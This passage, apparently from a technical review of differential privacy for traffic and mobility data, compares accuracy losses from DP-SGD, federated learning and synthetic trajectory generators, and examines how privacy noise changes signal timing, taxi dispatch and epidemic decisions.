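Raising ε above 2 made almost no difference. DeepAR scored 0.142 at ε = 2 and 0.141 at ε = 8, still 14% worse than without privacy. The experiment's design probably explains this more than a fundamental limit does. Schuchardt and colleagues kept σ at 4 for every ε and trained until they had used the privacy budget or reached a maximum number of passes, so a larger ε allowed longer training but did not reduce the noise in each step. An engineer who could accept ε = 8 would normally use less noise.

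The table compares the losses in the two studies. The Paris errors are in people, and the California errors are CRPS values. The last column shows how much of the model's improvement over a naive forecast disappeared when privacy was added. The naive forecast repeats the last count in Paris and the previous day's reading in California.

| Study and method | What ε covers | ε | Error without privacy | Error with privacy | Naive forecast | Improvement lost |
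|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcolezi and colleagues, Paris, input perturbation | One half-hour | 0.0399 | 1,214 | 1,222 | 1,504 | 3% |
| Arcolezi and colleagues, Paris, input perturbation | One half-hour | 0.0317 | 1,214 | 1,248 | 1,504 | 12% |
| Arcolezi and colleagues, Paris, DP-SGD | One training example | 0.0317 | 1,214 | 1,231 | 1,504 | 6% |
| Schuchardt and colleagues, California, DeepAR | One hourly reading at one sensor | 1 | 0.124 | 0.145 | 0.251 | 17% |
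| Schuchardt and colleagues, California, DeepAR | One hourly reading at one sensor | 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.157 | 0.251 | 26% |
| Schuchardt and colleagues, California, iTransformer | One hourly reading at one sensor | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.211 | 0.251 | 66% |
| Schuchardt and colleagues, California, DeepAR | Eight hourly readings at one sensor | 4 | 0.124 | 0.166 | 0.251 | 33% |

The California guarantee protects a sensor's readings but not a driver's whole journey. In one respect it is stricter than a driver needs, because it covers a change in a reading to any value, while a single car barely affects an hourly reading on a motorway. Schuchardt and colleagues tested adding a little noise to the values the model is trained to predict, which gives extra privacy if one person can change a reading by only a tiny amount. At ε = 0.5, this improved DeepAR's score only from 0.156 to 0.154.

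The guarantee is too narrow in another respect. A commuter who passes 30 sensors twice a day affects 15,000 readings in a year of 250 working days, spread over 30 sensors. Schuchardt and colleagues tested groups of at most eight readings, all from the same sensor. Their results show that DP-SGD can produce useful road forecasts, but not how much accuracy those forecasts would lose if the guarantee covered that commuter.

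### Models that combine neighbouring roads

Congestion spreads from one road to the next, so many forecasters use a graph neural network, which treats sensors as points connected by roads and combines each sensor's readings with those of its neighbours. This makes DP-SGD harder to apply. If the network passes information along two links, one sensor's reading influences the forecasts for that sensor, its neighbours and their neighbours. With ten sensors in that group, the reading can change ten gradients, and clipping each gradient to length C still leaves the reading with up to ten times the influence that the standard guarantee assumes.

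*Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) says earlier attempts to extend DP-SGD to arbitrary models on graphs were limited by how they sampled the data and analysed the privacy loss. It proposes training on batches of small subgraphs and calculating how much privacy the random choice of subgraphs provides. This gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than existing versions of DP-SGD and specially designed private networks. The method is for graphs in general, so its accuracy loss on road networks still has to be measured.

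An older experiment suggests that privacy noise could cancel out the benefit of using data from neighbouring roads. *Distributed LSTM-Learning from Differentially Private Label Proportions* (2023) tested forecasters that receive summaries of traffic from nearby sensors, using two standard road datasets from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Without noise, one of these forecasters was the most accurate method on both datasets. When the sensors added differentially private noise to the summaries, the forecasts became less accurate than those made with no information from neighbours. Separate models may therefore be more accurate when each sensor's data must be protected.

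The accuracy lost with DP-SGD also depends on the model's task. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) found a substantial loss for models that generate whole trips, which is harder than predicting an hourly reading.

### Federated learning without added noise

Many traffic forecasting models described as "privacy-preserving" use federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) introduced an early example, FedGRU, in *Privacy-preserving Traffic Flow Prediction*. A central server sends a copy of the model to each participating organisation, such as a city agency, private company or detector station. Each organisation trains its copy on its own traffic records and returns only the new parameters. The server averages these into a new model and repeats the process until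 the model stops improving.

Federated learning can reduce accuracy even without added noise. Liu, Yu and colleagues predicted traffic five minutes ahead at road detectors in California. Their federated model, FedGRU, had a mean absolute error of 7.96 vehicles, compared with 7.20 for the same kind of network trained on all the data together, an increase of about 11%. The error grew when more participants joined.

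FedGRU beat three of the four other methods, but the worst of them had an error only 9.04% higher than FedGRU's. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that FedGRU's accuracy is 90.96% higher than that of advanced deep learning models, which the results do not support. The 90.96% is apparently 100 minus 9.04.

Predictions of where individuals go next can lose much more accuracy. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Aware Human Mobility Modeling*, Castro Elizondo, Gjoreski and Langheinrich (2022) trained a network on check-ins from the Foursquare app. It predicted the next place correctly 23.5% of the time with ordinary training, 13.1% with the data divided between two participants and 9.1% with four. Using twenty times as many training rounds raised the four-participant result only to 11.3%. A federated version with a single participant reached 25.0%, so the federated software did not cause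 the loss. Training also became less stable as the data was divided among more participants.

Ordinary federated learning does not provide differential privacy, despite this loss of accuracy. The parameters that a participant returns depend on its data, and nothing limits how much one person's records can change them. A curious server operator knows both the model sent to the participant and the parameters returned. The operator can guess the locations in the training data, calculate the update they would have produced, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one.

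*Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) used a gradient inversion attack to recover accurate original locations from the gradients that participants share. The experiments did not include traffic flow forecasting, which the paper leaves for future research. The risk may be smaller when an organisation trains on roadside counts, because even a perfect reconstruction would reveal only those counts. It is much more serious when a phone trains on its owner's movements.

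### Adding noise to federated learning

Participants can defend against such attacks by clipping their updates and adding noise before sending them. The survey *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) describes a traffic forecaster that adds Gaussian noise to its gradients in this way. Another system in the survey does the same for predicted trajectories, because some information still leaks when the raw data stays local.

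The amount of noise depends heavily on who needs protection. Suppose the server averages updates, each with a length of at most C. With 10,000 phones, removing one phone changes the average by at most C/10,000. With 20 organisations, removing one changes it by up to C/20, so hiding an organisation's participation takes 500 times as much noise in the average. A small group of transport agencies therefore can't hide all of one agency's data without adding a lot of noise. Each agency could instead use DP-SGD on its own records to protect the travellers in them, but the privacy losses would add up for someone who appears in several agencies' data.

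As with counts, local noise reduces accuracy more than central noise. With central noise, a trusted server adds noise once, to the total. If every participant adds that same amount of noise instead, the error in the average is about 4.5 times as large for 20 organisations and 100 times as large for 10,000 phones.

Privacy defences that work for other data may not transfer well to location data. *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that good results are hard to achieve when existing differential privacy defences are applied directly to federated learning on spatiotemporal data. An attacker can use what it learned in one training round to improve its guess in the next, which complicates defence. The paper proposes adapting the protection as training proceeds.

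Studies that add noise to federated traffic models differ in what they protect. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Fair and Efficient Urban Traffic Optimization* (2025) defines its guarantee for a single record, so a traveller with many records gets weaker protection. Lonare and Bhramaramba, in *Federated Approach for Privacy-Preserving Traffic Prediction Using Graph Convolutional Network*, let each participant set its own privacy budget, so a traveller's protection depends on which participant holds the data. They describe the resulting forecasts as accurate.

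Some studies aim to protect the layout of the sensor network rather than travellers. *A Short-Term Traffic Flow Prediction Method Based on Personalized Lightweight Federated Learning* mentions a graph model that hides this layout by applying differential privacy to the table of connections between sensors. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also aim to keep the network's topology private in *Node-Level Federated Learning with Adaptive Personalized Aggregation for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Prediction*. An operator might have good reasons to keep its sensor layout secret, but doing so does not limit what the model reveals about a driver.

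Other recent research tries to recover the accuracy that federated learning loses. In *Federated Learning with Graph-Based Aggregation for Traffic Forecasting* (2025), each participant is one sensor or a local group of sensors, and the server uses the road network when it combines their models. *FedLLM* (2026) trains a language model to forecast motorway traffic and explain its forecasts, and it protects privacy only by keeping the raw data with each participant. Dividing a road network among participants hides congestion as it moves from one area to the next. In *FedeRICo* (Orozco and Luo, 2026), participants therefore exchange extra signals about traffic at the boundaries, which made the forecasts more accurate than those of earlier federated methods on four datasets. Those signals also depend on the data, so a differential privacy guarantee would have to cover them as well as the model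 updates.

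## Can synthetic trips replace real ones?

A data holder that trains a traffic forecaster with DP-SGD gets one protected model. Training each additional model requires the real trips again and uses more of the privacy budget. Synthetic trajectories, artificial trips generated by a model fitted to real ones, could avoid this. The holder would fit one generator and publish its trips for anyone to train on. If the generator satisfies differential privacy, its guarantee also covers every later use of the published trips, by the post-processing property.

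Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PrivTrace*, concede that synthetic data would work no better than publishing the required statistics directly. Synthetic trips are more flexible, however, because existing software can process them without changes and analysts can use them for questions that nobody had thought of when the holder published the data.

### How real trips leak into synthetic ones

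Synthetic trips are not automatically private. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, a 2025 study by Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues, identifies two ways real data can reach the output.

Synthetic trips can reveal real ones in two ways. During training, a generator's parameters store information about the real trips, and a generator that has memorised a trip can reproduce it. During generation, many generators also need attributes of a real trip as input for each trip they produce. DiffTraj, a leading generator, takes eight, including the departure time, average speed, and start and end areas. LSTM-TrajGAN takes an entire real trip and, after too much training, can return it almost unchanged.

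DP-SGD protects only against leaks through the trained model, so it gives no guarantee to people whose trips supply the attributes at generation. An unconditional generator avoids this second leak because it starts from random numbers alone.

### PrivTrace: a random walk on noisy counts

PrivTrace doesn't use a neural network. It generates trips in three steps:

1. It lays a coarse grid over the map and takes a noisy count of the trips through each cell. It then divides the busy cells into smaller ones.
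2. It counts how often trips go from one cell to another and how often they follow each sequence of three cells, and adds Laplace noise to both sets of counts. The first set gives a first-order Markov model, in which the next cell depends only on the current one. The second gives a second-order model, in which it also depends on the previous cell.
3. It picks a starting cell and takes a random walk, drawing one cell after another from these models until it draws a marker for the end of the trip. It then places a point at random within each cell.

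The second-order model can distinguish a car driving north through a junction from one driving south, but it spreads the same trips over many more counts. With 300 cells, the first-order model has 90,000 possible transitions and the second-order model has 27 million. A third-order model would have 8.1 billion, and Wang and colleagues found that its extra noise outweighs the extra information. PrivTrace uses the first-order model where counts are small compared with the noise, or where one next cell is at least five times as common as any other, and the second-order model elsewhere.

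A trip can cross any number of cells, so PrivTrace divides each trip's counts by its length, which limits the trip's total influence to 1. This gives long trips too little weight. To correct for that, PrivTrace estimates the number of trips between each pair of cells by assuming that people take the shortest route.

Wang and colleagues proved that PrivTrace is ε-differentially private for a single trajectory. They tested it at ε between 0.2 and 2 on 200,000 taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, on the GeoLife dataset, and on simulated trips in California. In most tests, its errors were less than half those of two earlier methods. It was less accurate for long trips than for short ones. They also found that the published code for one earlier method, AdaTrace, had steps that did not satisfy differential privacy, so a proof on paper does not guarantee that the software provides the same protection.

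### Neural generators trained with DP-SGD

Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues tested three types of neural generator. A diffusion model (here, DiffTraj) learns to remove noise from trips, then turns pure noise into new ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress trips into a few numbers and rebuild them, then makes new trips from random numbers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell synthetic trips from real ones.

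The experiments used 1,559,209 taxi trips from Porto and a preprocessed version of GeoLife with 69,504 trips. The data contained only locations, without times, so the synthetic trips could not be used to train a model of speeds or travel times. Each model was trained five times, and after each run 3,000 synthetic trips were compared with 3,000 real ones.

The guarantee was ε = 10 per trajectory, which the paper considers the largest value that is still realistic. A guarantee this weak does not rule out an attacker becoming nearly certain that a particular trip was in the data. Drivers get even less protection, because the guarantee covers single trips and the Porto data contain about 3,500 trips for each of 442 taxis.

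The table defines the study's eleven metrics and gives the Porto results for the diffusion model with real attributes as input. Lower is better for every metric except hotspot overlap, where higher is better.

| Metric | What it measures | Without DP-SGD | With DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | How far the synthetic points would have to move to match the real ones, averaged over many directions | 0.00054 | 0.00108 |
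| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Difference in the share of points in each cell of a 64 by 64 grid | 0.031 | 0.097 |
| Hausdorff distance, all points | Longest distance from a point in one dataset to the nearest point in the other | 1,617 m | 2,320 m |
| Range error | Average error when counting the points inside randomly placed circles | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Hotspot overlap | Agreement on which 5% of grid cells are busiest | 96% | 87% |
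| Hausdorff distance, trips | Largest gap between a synthetic trip and the real trip matched to it | 867 m | 1,252 m |
| Haversine distance | Average gap between corresponding points of the two trips | 741 m | 977 m |
| Dynamic time warping | Total gap between the two trips after pairing their points in the most favourable way | 51,700 m | 81,000 m |
| Travelled distance | Difference in the distribution of trip lengths | 0.047 | 0.223 |
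| Diameter | Difference in the distribution of the greatest distance between two points of a trip | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Trip error | Difference in how often trips connect each pair of start and end areas | 0.154 | 0.257 |

All eleven metrics became worse. Three of them measure the gaps between matched trips, which are smallest when the generator copies real trips, so a good score on these three can be a sign of poor privacy.

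The next table compares all three model types on Porto using the first metric, one of the study's two main measures of accuracy.

| Model | Real attributes as input | Error without DP-SGD | Error with DP-SGD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Yes | 0.00054 | 0.00108 | 2.0 |
| VAE | Yes | 0.00055 | 0.00129 | 2.4 |
| GAN | Yes | 0.00234 | 0.00154 | 0.7 |
| Diffusion | No | 0.00328 | 0.00272 | 0.8 |
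| VAE | No | 0.00153 | 0.0123 | 8.0 |
| GAN | No | 0.00320 | 0.00404 | 1.3 |

With DP-SGD, the error roughly doubled for the diffusion model and VAE that received real attributes, and rose eightfold for the VAE that did not. The unconditional diffusion model appears to improve, but Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues regard this as an outlier, and the model's Jensen–Shannon divergence rose 2.6 times.

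Full protection increases error by more than the doubling seen in those two models, which still used unprotected attributes. Removing the attributes from the diffusion model raised its error sixfold before any noise was added. With DP-SGD and no real inputs, the diffusion model had five times the error of the best unprotected model.

As a compromise, the study also tried protecting the attributes by compressing the input from each real trip into eight numbers, limiting their size and adding Laplace noise at ε = 10. Combining this with DP-SGD improved the GAN on both datasets and the diffusion model on GeoLife, but made the diffusion model worse on Porto.

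### Which model is best with privacy?

On the Porto data, the diffusion model was the most accurate without privacy, but the GAN was the most accurate on most measures of point locations when the models were trained with DP-SGD. An engineer therefore can't rely on accuracy without privacy to choose a model for use with DP-SGD. The study suggests that the GAN may do better because noise is added only to its generator, which has about half as many parameters as the other models.

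The GAN's lead may also partly reflect weaker privacy protection. The study trained the discriminator without DP-SGD because it would not be published. But the generator learns about real trips through the discriminator, so one real trip can affect every gradient the generator receives. As with graph neural networks, this is more influence than the standard DP-SGD proof used in the study allows for. The GAN's true ε could therefore be well above 10. The unconditional diffusion model and VAE do not have this problem.

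DP-SGD generally made training 5 to 10 times slower. With real attributes as input, the diffusion model took 53 hours to train instead of 6. The VAE slowed by a larger factor, from about 2 hours to 33.

### What the synthetic trips keep and lose

On the Porto data, the protected trips kept the overall shape of the city's traffic. Their busiest cells mostly matched the real ones, with an overlap of 83% for the unconditional diffusion model. But they lost the road network. On a map, the unprotected diffusion model's trips follow individual streets, while the protected trips are scattered around the busy areas. Such data can show which districts are busy, but a noisy table of counts would do that more simply.

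The synthetic GeoLife trips were largely unusable. DP-SGD raised the unconditional diffusion model's error fourfold and cut its hotspot overlap from 83% to 26%. Even at ε = 50, the error was 2.5 times as large as without DP-SGD. GeoLife has less than a twentieth as many trips as Porto, so it has much less data to outweigh the noise.

PrivTrace did worse than most of the protected networks on Porto, with a hotspot overlap of 67%. On GeoLife, it had a higher overlap (79%) than any fully protected network at ε = 10, although the GAN matched the overall distribution of points better. The comparison may be unfair to PrivTrace, because its published code uses different grid settings from the paper, and the paper's formulas produced too many cells for the program to finish. Even with the code's settings, it ran for 94 hours on Porto, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported less than ten minutes.

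The diffusion model Diff-RNTraj keeps synthetic trips on roads by generating them directly on a road map, but it has no formal privacy guarantee. *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) aims to combine road networks with local differential privacy.

### Generators without privacy noise

Synthetic trips can be inaccurate even without privacy noise. In *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) evaluated three generators that have no differential privacy: LSTM-TrajGAN, the related exGAN, and a diffusion model called TrajGDM. They checked whether the synthetic data preserve the real data's statistics, obey physical limits and work for practical tasks, for both single points and whole trips.

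On daily GeoLife trips, next-location prediction was 51% accurate with real data but only 14% with exGAN's trips, 13% with LSTM-TrajGAN's and 5% with TrajGDM's. Road maps reconstructed from the trips had an average error of 51 metres with real trips, about 130 metres with exGAN's and LSTM-TrajGAN's, and 1.7 kilometres with TrajGDM's. For New York check-ins, 32% to 61% of the synthetic trajectories were implausible, compared with 7.5% of the real ones. Predictions of overall flows were much closer to those from real data, so synthetic trips can be good enough for predicting totals and still be poor training data for a model of individual movements.

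LSTM-TrajGAN and exGAN were usually more accurate than TrajGDM, but they transform real trips instead of starting from random numbers. Cherigui and colleagues call them "blurring models" and showed that the blurring hides very little. They ran a membership inference attack, which tests whether a given person's data was used. The attacker measures the distance between a known trip and the nearest published one, and concludes that the known trip was an input if the distance is below a threshold. The attacker finds a good threshold by training a copy of the generator on similar data.

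For LSTM-TrajGAN on the New York data, the attacker was right 98.5% of the time. The attacker was equally accurate with only the published trips to train the copy, and still 84% accurate when knowing only a quarter of the target's visits.

Earlier research had judged LSTM-TrajGAN safer because a program that matches trips to the people who made them was 94% accurate on real trips but only 46% accurate on synthetic ones. However, the program had learned patterns from real trips that didn't fit the synthetic ones. When Cherigui and colleagues trained it on synthetic trips, its accuracy on them rose to 76%.

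A second evaluation seems to contradict these results. In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked four generators using full access to their parameters. They measured how often the attack scored a trip from the training data higher than one from outside it, so guessing would give 50%. The result was 70% for MoveSim, a GAN, but about 50% for LSTM-TrajGAN, DiffTraj and Diff-RNTraj.

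The two studies tested for different leaks. Bouras and colleagues looked for trips used to train LSTM-TrajGAN, while Cherigui and colleagues looked for trips fed into it at generation. A generator can pass the first test and fail the second badly. A score of 50% shows only that one kind of attack failed. None of the generators in these two studies has a formal guarantee that would limit the success of a better attack.

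Privacy tests of trajectory generators are rare. Bouras and colleagues found no privacy evaluation in the diffusion and VAE papers they examined, and no earlier membership inference attack on any of the trajectory generators. They also note that the proofs behind some generators advertised as differentially private are flawed.

### Adding noise only to memorised trips

Guépin, Cisse and colleagues at the phone operator Orange consider the noise required by differential privacy too damaging for trajectories. *diffGHOST* (2026) proposes adding noise only where a generator has memorised its training data. The method sorts real trips into groups with similar shapes and trains a diffusion model to generate trips for each group. A synthetic trip counts as memorised if it is much closer to one real trip than to the next nearest. If a group produces too many such trips, the method adds Laplace noise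 to all the trips generated for that group.

This method leaves most trips untouched, but it is designed to provide a form of k-anonymity within the noisy groups and has no ε. The test for memorisation can also miss repeated journeys. If a commuter drove the same route 50 times, a synthetic copy of that route would pass because the nearest and second-nearest real trips would both belong to that commuter.

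### A Japanese dataset built from totals

Another approach is to generate synthetic trips without giving the generator any individual trajectories. Ozaki, Susuta and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Dataset of Individual Daily Trajectories for City-Scale Mobility Analytics*, describe a commercial dataset of this kind for Tokyo's 23 central wards and Fukuoka Prefecture. GEOTRA, a joint venture of KDDI and the trading house Mitsui, builds it from KDDI's hourly trip tables, which use a 125-metre grid and are divided by sex and age group. Shida and colleagues refined tables of this kind.

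GEOTRA creates one virtual resident for each real one and uses census data to place them at home. A program then repeatedly adjusts their movements until the totals match KDDI's tables. The new version also matches summary figures for the time between successive arrivals and a known pattern in how many places people visit per day. Finally, traffic simulation software gives each trip a route along real roads or public transport lines.

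With the settings Ozaki and colleagues recommend, flows between cells differed from KDDI's tables by at most 10%. The researchers consider this acceptable because day-to-day variation causes an error of about 20% in a table averaged over 20 weekdays. The typical error in the time between arrivals fell from 53 minutes to 33 minutes in Tokyo and 36 minutes in Fukuoka.

These trips follow roads, unlike the protected trips from Porto, because the generator takes the road network from a public map instead of learning it from private data. But the routes come from the software's assumptions, so the dataset can't show which streets drivers prefer. The tables also don't record which trips belong to the same person, so each virtual resident's day is a plausible combination of trips that may not match anyone's real day.

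The 10% error is a poor guide to accuracy in quiet places. The program treats the small counts that KDDI suppressed as zeros, and penalises a synthetic trip there 15 times as heavily as an error elsewhere. It therefore tends to leave out real trips made by only a few people, so the synthetic data have the same gaps as the tables.

The generator receives no individual trajectories, so it cannot memorise and copy one. However, the dataset has no formal privacy guarantee, because KDDI suppresses small counts but adds no calibrated noise. KDDI could provide one by adding differentially private noise to both the flow tables and the time summaries before handing them over. Every synthetic trip built from them would then be covered, because post-processing preserves differential privacy, but the noise would increase errors on a grid this fine.

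## Do the errors change traffic and planning decisions?

Transport agencies use counts to decide whether a village gets a bus, which road to repair first or how long a light stays green, and they rarely need an exact figure. Whether an error changes the decision depends on its size and on how close the true count is to a threshold. Suppose a council funds a bus on any route with at least 50 daily trips and protects the counts with Laplace noise of scale 10. A route with 55 daily trips would be refused a bus about 30% of the time, while a route with 500 would still get one even if the count were off by 400.

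Noise changes rankings mainly when the true counts are close, as with the rural bus routes compared earlier. Peaks are harder to get right, because an agency looking for the most congested of several thousand roads may well pick one where the noise happened to be large, even if the average error is small.

### Signal timing

A standard rule for traffic signals, Webster's formula, sets the length of a full cycle in seconds:

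cycle = (1.5 × lost time + 5) / (1 − Y).

Lost time is the part of each cycle in which no traffic moves, and Y is the share of the junction's capacity that traffic uses. The table shows what happens if an agency overestimates all demand by 3% at a junction with 12 seconds of lost time.

| Y | Cycle with exact demand | Cycle with demand 3% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 s | 47 s |
| 0.8 | 115 s | 131 s |
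| 0.93 | 329 s | 546 s |

A 3% error barely changes the calculated signal cycle at a quiet junction but changes it noticeably at a busy one. At the busiest junction the calculated change is very large, but a controller with a maximum cycle of 150 seconds would use 150 seconds with or without the error. The division of green time between directions also stays the same if the error is the same percentage for every direction.

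The last row of the table corresponds to a simulation of three junctions in Hangzhou, China, in *Fostering Data Collaboration in Digital Transportation Marketplaces* (Wang, Yu and Yang, 2026). The simulated city has no road sensors and asks two companies, whose fleets each make up 20% of the traffic, for data on where and when their vehicles joined queues. The companies add Gaussian noise to summaries of these data, with a privacy guarantee that covers one trajectory, and the city uses the result to estimate demand and retime the signals. Noise matters less as fleets grow, because doubling the number of recorded trips halves the error that noise causes in the estimated growth of a queue.

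The city's benefit rose steadily with ε, but so did the companies' loss of privacy. When the city insisted on very accurate data, the companies refused to share any, and the city did best by accepting moderate noise. This result depends on how much the companies care about privacy, which Wang and colleagues had to assume. They also express the benefits as utility scores, which don't show how many seconds of delay a given ε would add for drivers.

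In *Privacy-Preserving Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in a Connected Vehicle Environment*, Tan and Yang (2023) simulated signals that respond to traffic as it arrives, at a junction where 20% to 90% of vehicles could send data. For each stream of traffic, the controller received three totals: the number of connected vehicles in the queue, the sum of their positions in it and the sum of their arrival times. The vehicles used a cryptographic protocol to compute these totals without revealing their own values, and jointly added Laplace noise. The controller then chose new timings every half cycle.

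In heavy traffic, the noise had only a "marginal" effect on delay, stops and leftover queues. Tan and Yang plot the delays but don't state the extra seconds per vehicle. They also tested a controller that accounts for 400 possible versions of the true traffic behind the noisy totals. In heavy traffic, it left fewer vehicles waiting at the end of a green light and caused slightly less delay than the simpler private controller. But in light traffic with 20% connected vehicles, it caused more delay than ordinary signals that use sensors in the road to detect gaps between vehicles.

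The effect in heavy traffic is small largely because the protection is weak. Tan and Yang set ε indirectly, from the risk they would accept of someone identifying a vehicle's direction. With 50 connected vehicles, their default setting gives an ε of about 3.5 for each total, so the noise in the number of queued vehicles averages only 0.3. A queued car affects three totals, so its privacy loss is about 10.5 in one half cycle, and stopping at ten such junctions would raise it to about 105. Cars beyond the eighth place in a queue get an even weaker guarantee, because the noise in the position totals fully covers only the first eight places.

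### False alarms in live traffic counts

To redirect traffic around congestion, a city needs to know which routes vehicles are taking now. *Differential Privacy for Distributed Traffic Monitoring in Smart Cities* (Gelderie, Luff and Brodschelm) presents algorithms that count the vehicles on every possible route between tracking points such as traffic lights. Each vehicle keeps the same random identifier for at most T points, and the privacy guarantee covers everything recorded under that identifier. A vehicle that travels further gets a new identifier, so a long trip uses ε several times.

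Their simplest algorithm adds Laplace noise of scale 2T/ε to every route count at every update. They proved that, with probability 1 − β, the largest error anywhere is at most

(2T / ε) × ln(updates × routes / β).

Suppose a small city has 100 tracking points with three ways onward from each, and follows vehicles for up to five points. That makes 12,100 possible routes. At ε = 1, the average error in each route's count is 10 vehicles. But if the city updates the counts every minute for an hour, it publishes 726,000 of them, and the formula's 95% confidence bound on the largest error is about 165 vehicles.

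A rule that raises an alarm whenever a count is 50 vehicles above normal would then produce around 2,400 false alarms an hour from noise alone. The city could raise the threshold to 165, but would then miss most real congestion on small roads. It would do better to watch fewer routes or to wait until several updates in a row look abnormal. Gelderie and colleagues analyse the noise in the counts, not its effect on traffic, and the number of missed or false alarms would depend on which rule a city used.

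### Dispatching taxis

A dispatcher chooses between vehicles, so location noise matters most when several are nearby. Prorok and Kumar (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Vehicle Assignment for Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, tested this with records of 11 million taxi rides in New York. A taxi normally reports where it became free, which reveals where its last passenger got out. In their system, the taxi adds planar Laplace noise to that position before reporting it. Their ε of 0.02 shifts the position by 100 metres on average, assuming they measured distance in metres.

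In a simulation of a full day of rides in Manhattan, with up to 6,000 taxis, the average wait rose from 181 seconds with exact positions to 234 seconds with noisy ones, an increase of about 30%. The relative increase was greater when there were many free taxis for each passenger. An error of 100 metres rarely changes which car is best if the nearest one is a kilometre away, but it often does if four cars are waiting within two blocks.

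Prorok and Kumar recovered most of this loss by sending more than one taxi to some passengers. The taxis privately work out which of them is closest, and the others pretend to make the trip so the dispatcher can't tell which one carried the passenger. This cut the average wait to 191 seconds, 6% more than without privacy. The waiting times don't account for the extra driving, which would add traffic and fuel use in a busy city. The privacy guarantee covers only a single drop-off, so someone who takes ten rides has a total ε ten times as large. The dispatcher also still knows exactly where each ride began.

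### Route guidance learned from noisy updates

Noise added during training can affect every later decision a model makes. Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, simulated 50 vehicles that learn together which way to turn at each junction. The vehicles train by federated learning for 100 rounds, and each adds noise to its parameters before a roadside unit averages them.

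The table gives the average travel time over the last ten rounds, in seconds. Without privacy it was 112 seconds.

| Way of adding noise | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random bit per parameter, vehicles paired | 165 | 145 | 126 |
| One random bit per parameter, vehicles independent | 207 | 188 | 138 |
| Laplace noise | 257 | 197 | 122 |
| Gaussian noise | 413 | 226 | 165 |

With Gaussian noise at ε = 0.3, 23% of vehicles reached their destination within the ten-minute limit, compared with 90% without privacy. The paired method works better because two vehicles use opposite random numbers, so their errors tend to cancel when the roadside unit averages them. Differences of 10 or 20 seconds in the table may be due to chance, since travel times varied by about 37 seconds between runs even without privacy.

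The gap also narrowed under more realistic conditions, when Salehi and colleagues simulated the radio links between vehicles and the roadside unit. Many uploads failed because vehicles drove out of range, but more of the one-bit updates got through because they are much smaller than exact ones. At ε = 1, the average travel time was 167 seconds with the paired method and 153 seconds without privacy, a difference of 14 seconds instead of 33.

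Each of these values of ε covers only one parameter in one round. The model has tens of thousands of parameters, so under simple composition the total ε for all of a vehicle's updates is enormous. A delay of 33 seconds per trip therefore comes with weaker protection than ε = 1 would normally suggest.

### Epidemic decisions from phone data

*Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* is the fullest study of how these errors affect decisions. It measures how often officials would make the same choice with noisy data as with exact data. The researchers used the phone records of about 7 million people to count daily trips between areas of Afghanistan. They then added Laplace noise to each count and set every result below 15 to zero. At ε = 0.1, the median error in a count between two provinces was six trips, or about 2.5%.

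They then fed the counts into a model of an epidemic that spreads as people travel. The model ran for 305 days, and officials in each area imposed restrictions whenever the model estimated that at least 20% of residents were infected. Accuracy is the share of daily decisions that matched those based on exact counts. Recall is the share of days with restrictions under the exact counts that also had restrictions under the noisy counts.

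| Where the epidemic starts | ε | Accuracy, provinces | Recall, provinces | Accuracy, districts | Recall, districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | 0.1 | 98% | 95% | 83% | 64% |
| Kabul | 0.5 | 99% | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| Kabul | 1 | 99% | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| Hirat | 0.1 | 90% | 63% | 64% | 18% |
| Hirat | 0.5 | 96% | 85% | 72% | 35% |
| Hirat | 1 | 97% | 89% | 77% | 45% |
| Random area | 0.1 | 93% | 74% | 71% | 34% |
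| Random area | 0.5 | 97% | 89% | 79% | 53% |
| Random area | 1 | 98% | 93% | 82% | 59% |

At ε = 0.5, accuracy was 96–99% for Afghanistan's 34 provinces and 72–91% for its 421 districts. The district figures overstate how useful the noisy data is, because on most days the right decision is to do nothing. The accuracy, recall and false alarms for Hirat imply that restrictions were warranted about a fifth of the time, based on the exact data. Officials who never imposed any would therefore have matched about 80% of the exact decisions, compared with 72% using the noisy data. The noisy district data had a recall of 35%, so it missed nearly two thirds of the days when restrictions were warranted.

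Where the epidemic started made a large difference because Kabul has about 18,600 outgoing trips a day and Hirat only 3,700. An epidemic that starts in Hirat spreads through smaller flows, which noise and suppression distort more. The model also received case numbers only on the first day, so no later data corrected early errors in the predicted spread.

The ε in the table covers one trip. The average subscriber made 14 trips between provinces and 52 between districts over the 305 days, so ε = 0.5 per trip adds up to 7 for the province tables and 26 for the district tables. Formally, a privacy loss of 7 limits the change in an attacker's odds to a factor of e^7, or about 1,100, although the paper describes it as letting an attacker learn at most seven times as much.

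### Why more noise sometimes gave better totals

The same researchers also tested decisions about where to send aid after a disaster. They used a week of phone records from the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan and another from the 2008 Lake Kivu earthquake in Rwanda. Officials wanted to know how many people had left the affected area and which three areas had the largest flows.

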